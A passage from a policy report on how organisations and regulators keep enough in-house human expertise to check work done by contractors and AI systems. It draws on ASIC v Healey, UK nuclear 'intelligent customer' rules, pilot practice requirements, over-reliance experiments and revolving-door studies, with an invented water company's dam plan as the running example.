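The Australian case *ASIC v Healey* (2011) concerned directors of Centro Properties Group, a shopping centre owner, who had relied on others to get the accounts right. The group's published accounts for 2007 classed about A$1.5 billion of debt as long-term although it was due within a year, and left out US$1.75 billion in guarantees that the group had given after the financial year ended. The directors had approved the accounts after management prepared them and the auditors, PricewaterhouseCoopers, raised no objection.

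Justice Middleton of the Federal Court decided that the directors had breached their duties. They could take advice from specialists, but they had to read the accounts themselves and compare them with what they already knew about the company, including its debts and guarantees. A director doesn't have to be an accountant, but needs to know that a current liability is due within a year. The judge also rejected the excuse that the board papers were too long and complicated, because a board can control how much information it receives. A court might reject the same excuse from a board that lets AI produce more pages than it can read.

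The case sets a minimum that every director has to understand, without requiring specialist knowledge, and directors must meet it again for each year's accounts. Applying the same reasoning to a dam plan would be a considerable extension, but a court that did so might blame directors who knew that the last inspection had called for a ground survey and didn't notice that the plan delayed it. It would be unlikely to blame them for misreading a borehole log. The penalties were mild and came after investors had already lost a great deal of money. The chief executive had to pay A$30,000, the chief financial officer could not manage a company for two years, and the other directors received no fine or ban.

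In 2011 the US government tried to prevent a similar dependence on contractors. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy's Policy Letter 11-01 covered "critical functions", which an agency needs to carry out and keep control of its mission. Contractors could do some of this work, but only if the agency kept enough employees with the training, experience and expertise to understand what it needed, think of alternatives and manage the contractor. The agency also had to be able to keep the work going if the contractor failed.

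This policy required lasting expertise, but each agency decided how many experts were enough. An agency that has lost its engineers is poorly equipped to judge how many it needs. Someone outside the agency needed to check its decision, as inspectors do in the British nuclear industry.

### The intelligent customer

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses companies to run nuclear sites. The licence holder stays responsible for safety even if contractors do the work, so it has to be an "intelligent customer" for whatever it buys. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide for inspectors, defines this as the ability to know where and when work is needed, specify it, set suitable standards, supervise it, and evaluate and accept it.

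The people who do this are part of the company's "core safety capability", the knowledge, experience and resources it must keep in-house to control nuclear safety at all times. They don't have to be able to do all the work themselves. If a contractor writes a safety case, the argument that a plant is safe to run, the company's staff need not be able to repeat the detailed calculations, but they have to check that the contractor used a suitable method and the right data, understand the limits of the analysis, and challenge it where necessary. They should also be able to present the argument to the regulator themselves.

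ONR prefers companies to employ these people directly but allows some exceptions. An "embedded contractor" can count towards the core safety capability and act as an intelligent customer. Embedded contractors go through the company's training and competence checks, follow its procedures and need no more supervision than an employee. This is looser than this report's definition of internal expertise, because their contract may be with another firm. Staff on loan from a parent company can also count, provided they can't go back to it unless there are arrangements to replace what they know.

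The firm that designed a new reactor can never count as part of the operating company's in-house expertise, although at first it may understand the plant better than anyone else. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the operating company to plan how it will take over that knowledge as the project moves from design to construction and then to operation.

Inspectors ask for evidence from particular contracts. They may ask how the company knew it needed outside help, where the specification came from, how it judged the technical quality of the bids, and how it decided the finished work was good enough. They also check whether the company depends on one person or one specialist contractor, and what it would do if it lost that person or contractor. The board is the "ultimate" intelligent customer, and ONR expects board members to have training for the role.

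The guide isn't law, but a licence condition supports it. ONR's *LC 36* sets out the condition, which requires a company to provide and maintain enough money and people to run its site safely, and to control any staffing change that could affect safety. Inspectors have to check that people can do their jobs, not just that the posts are filled. They also look for "salami slicing", in which a company makes a large change through a series of small ones that each look harmless. ONR can order a company to stop a reorganisation.

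The British rule goes further than the AI Act, because a company has to keep showing that it is competent, and an inspector with technical knowledge can question its staff. It is harder to show that the rule works. ONR lists events in which decisions about contractors played a direct part, including the construction of reactors at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland, and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion. These events are reasons to want intelligent customers, but they don't show how many accidents the rule has prevented. An inspector can also be wrong about a company's competence.

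Small organisations find the rule harder to satisfy. ONR's *Licensing and regulation of smaller licensee organisations with lower hazard installations* covers companies that typically have fewer than 50 people in posts that matter for nuclear safety. Often only one person knows how to do a particular job, or one person does several. ONR accepts that such companies will outsource more, but it still expects them to be able to define all the work they give to contractors and judge the results. It may itself look more closely at their suppliers.

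### When the contractor is an AI system

ONR defines a contractor as an organisation or person that supplies a product or service under a commercial contract. An AI company could fit that definition, but the AI system it supplies is neither an organisation nor a person, so treating the system as the contractor extends the rule. For the invented water company, the extended rule would look roughly like this.

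| What a nuclear inspector looks for | What the water company would have to show |
|---|---|
| The company knows when it needs outside help | It has decided which parts of the plan the AI system may draft and which need an engineer or a survey |
| It can explain its specification | Someone who knows how spillways fail wrote or checked the brief |
| It had good reasons for choosing the contractor | It tested this version of the AI system on old dam plans |
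| It checked the data and assumptions | Someone compared the plan with the borehole logs |
| It judged the finished work | A named engineer accepted the plan and can explain what would make it unsafe |
| It can present the safety argument | That engineer can defend the plan without asking the AI system |
| It can manage without the contractor | It can finish or postpone the plan if the supplier withdraws the AI system |

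An AI system should not count towards a company's own expertise, even if it has access to all the company's files and procedures. A company might compare it to an embedded contractor, who can count, but such a contractor needs no more supervision than an employee, and nobody can yet assume that of an AI system. The supplier can also change or withdraw the system at short notice. The system is more like the reactor's designer, which may know more than the customer but always remains outside the customer's organisation.

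The control on staffing changes may be the most useful part of the rule. Suppose the water company has five reviewers and, whenever one leaves, gives their work to AI. Each of the first two departures looks harmless, but after the third the company has only two reviewers, and perhaps neither can read a borehole log. A rule like the licence condition would make the company assess all the departures together before the third person left.

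The strongest objection is that the rule could keep a company from using good work. An AI system might one day design a safer spillway by a method that nobody on the staff can follow. If the company has to understand the limits of the analysis, it couldn't accept that design, even if the system had an excellent record. That restriction may be justified for a reactor or a large dam, where one mistake can kill many people, but it would make much less sense for a plan to repaint the company's offices. ONR already lets companies match the amount of oversight to the danger, and any version of the rule for AI would need to do the same.

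### Counting hours and landings

Some regulators require people to practise. Under the American rules that Gan and Gan summarise, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. That is 56 or 60 hours, about 11 per cent of a full-time job. Operators who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision before they can return to normal duty. Each year they also take an operating test and practise certain emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

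An American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. This is easy to check, but it doesn't show how much of each flight the pilot flew by hand. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to give pilots more manual flying because it had seen an increase in handling errors. In 2016 government auditors found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots who used automation could still fly well by hand, and was poorly placed to find out how often they flew that way. The landing rule was in force throughout, so a regulator can enforce a practice requirement and still not know whether people are practising the skill they are losing.

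Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent flying was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew a precise approach by hand. But the researchers did not assign the pilots different amounts of practice, so some of those who flew more may have been better for other reasons.

A practice rule for reviewers would have to count finding faults, rather than writing plans, as practice. Ordinary work won't provide enough of this practice if serious faults are rare. The reactor rules deal with this problem by requiring operators to practise for emergencies they may never meet in their careers. A dam regulator could likewise give reviewers old plans with known flaws, including some from cases less famous than Oroville, and test whether they find the flaws.

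### Keeping reviewers sharp

Mitchell and colleagues collect and propose many methods for keeping overseers skilled and alert. They don't test the methods, and the evidence varies a great deal from one method to another. To compare how much time the methods take, suppose the water company's reviewers handle 400 documents a year with AI and spend four hours on each, or 1,600 hours in all.

Reviewers could do some of the work without AI. If a review takes ten hours unaided and they review one document in ten that way, they spend 240 extra hours a year, or 15 per cent. The pilot studies suggest that regular practice helps, and Gan and Gan cite research in which medical trainees learned specific skills better from repeated practice on simulators than from traditional training. No experiment has shown how much unaided work keeps a reviewer of AI-written plans competent. The company would also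 have to make sure reviewers worked unaided, which proved difficult in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot.

The evidence is better for having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two similar methods, making people wait for the advice and showing it only on request. The 199 participants had AI help in choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Together, the three methods made people less likely to follow wrong advice than simply showing them the advice with an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance, so a company that lets its staff choose their own tools may lose the benefit. The experiment measured single decisions, not whether people kept their skills over several years.

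If writing down a first opinion takes half an hour per document, the water company will spend 200 hours a year on it. The company will also have a record of what reviewers thought without the AI's advice, which it could compare with later outcomes. This practice is less strict than the ERC's ban on delegating evaluation to AI, because reviewers still get the advice afterwards.

The method must change when AI has written the proposal itself, because a reviewer can't judge a plan before seeing it. The company's engineer could list what any ten-year plan for this dam must cover before opening the draft. The list would probably include a ground survey, so the engineer would notice that the plan postpones it. Nobody seems to have tested this version, but it takes little time and is meant to catch omissions, which are the hardest errors to notice in a fluent document.

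Rotation can mean moving people between tasks, or between working with AI and without it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation and compulsory breaks to prevent fatigue. In Anthropic's test, refusals fell during long sessions, which gives some support for breaks, although Anthropic didn't test whether a break would have restored people's attention. Rotation between subjects is riskier, because an engineer who moves between dams and pipelines every two years may stay alert but never learn enough about either.

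Organisations can also plant errors in ordinary work and see who catches them. Airport security already does something similar by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of real bags. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. If the water company plants 20 faulty documents a year, with two hours to prepare each and four to review it, the exercise takes 120 hours. With only 20 documents, a team that catches ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from roughly 30 to 70 per cent, and the results would be almost useless for judging each of the five reviewers. Larger tests, of the kind Gan and Gan describe, take more time.

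Planting errors in plans tests reviewers' competence but doesn't make them competent. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that the practice is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working for the score. Reviewers who expect a wrong total in every tenth plan may learn to check totals and neglect the rock at the dam site. The company can reduce this risk by having someone who understands dams invent new kinds of error, so even the test depends on having an expert. The company also has to keep a reliable list of the planted errors and remove them all before anyone acts on a plan.

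### Finding and paying the experts

None of these methods helps an organisation that has no experts left. An organisation could protect some junior posts from cuts so that it has people to replace its senior staff. There is no direct evidence that such posts preserve oversight in organisations that use AI. In Catrinescu's model, a firm that gives juniors practice produces less for years before it benefits. Protecting the posts wouldn't be enough, because a junior who spends three years passing on AI drafts may learn very little. Juniors also need to do some work without AI and have a senior colleague with time to comment on it.

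Keeping experienced people may be a better investment, at least in public works. Estimates by Liscow and colleagues imply that every dollar California saved when highway engineers retired added more than five dollars to construction costs. A state with similar results could pay its engineers much more to stay and still save money. This assumes that higher pay would persuade them, which the study didn't test.

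Regulators of AI find it harder to hire specialists, because the companies they oversee want the same people and can pay them far more. US law already lets several financial regulators pay above the normal government scale. This should help with recruitment, but a regulator that pays more could still hire people who are good at building AI systems but bad at judging safety arguments. Small bodies could share the cost of a specialist. For example, ten councils that each oversee one large festival a year could jointly employ a crowd specialist whom none could afford alone, and who would get ten times as much practice as one working for a single council.

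Secondments are a quicker solution. An engineer from an AI company who joins a regulator for a year brings knowledge that is hard to get otherwise. But the engineer may hesitate to criticise an employer they will return to, and the knowledge leaves with them. Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf had a similar conflict of interest. A regulator could instead send its own staff to work in industry. They would still answer to the regulator, although some might accept a job and stay.

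The prospect of such a job can affect decisions long before anyone leaves. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) studied US patent examiners, who decide which inventions get patents. Examiners approved more applications from firms that later hired them, and the patents they approved for those firms seemed to be of lower quality. Any body that approves proposals from possible future employers is in a similar situation.

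But future jobs can make officials stricter. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, followed 336 lawyers at the US financial regulator. Those who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcing the rules, perhaps because being tough showed their skill. The researchers found some signs of the opposite among lawyers based in Washington. The effect may depend on whether the next employer wants skill or favours.

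Both studies covered people leaving for industry. For people coming from industry, the closest evidence is Li's work on grant panels, which suggests that a regulator shouldn't exclude everyone with a connection. Reviewers close to an applicant were biased, but they were better at recognising good work. A regulator could bar new recruits from voting on their former employer's proposals for two years, but let them explain the technical issues to the colleagues who do vote. This restriction causes little difficulty for a regulator with ten spillway specialists. If it has three and two of them came from the same dam company, only one can vote on that company's plans, and no other specialist without a connection can check that person's reasoning.
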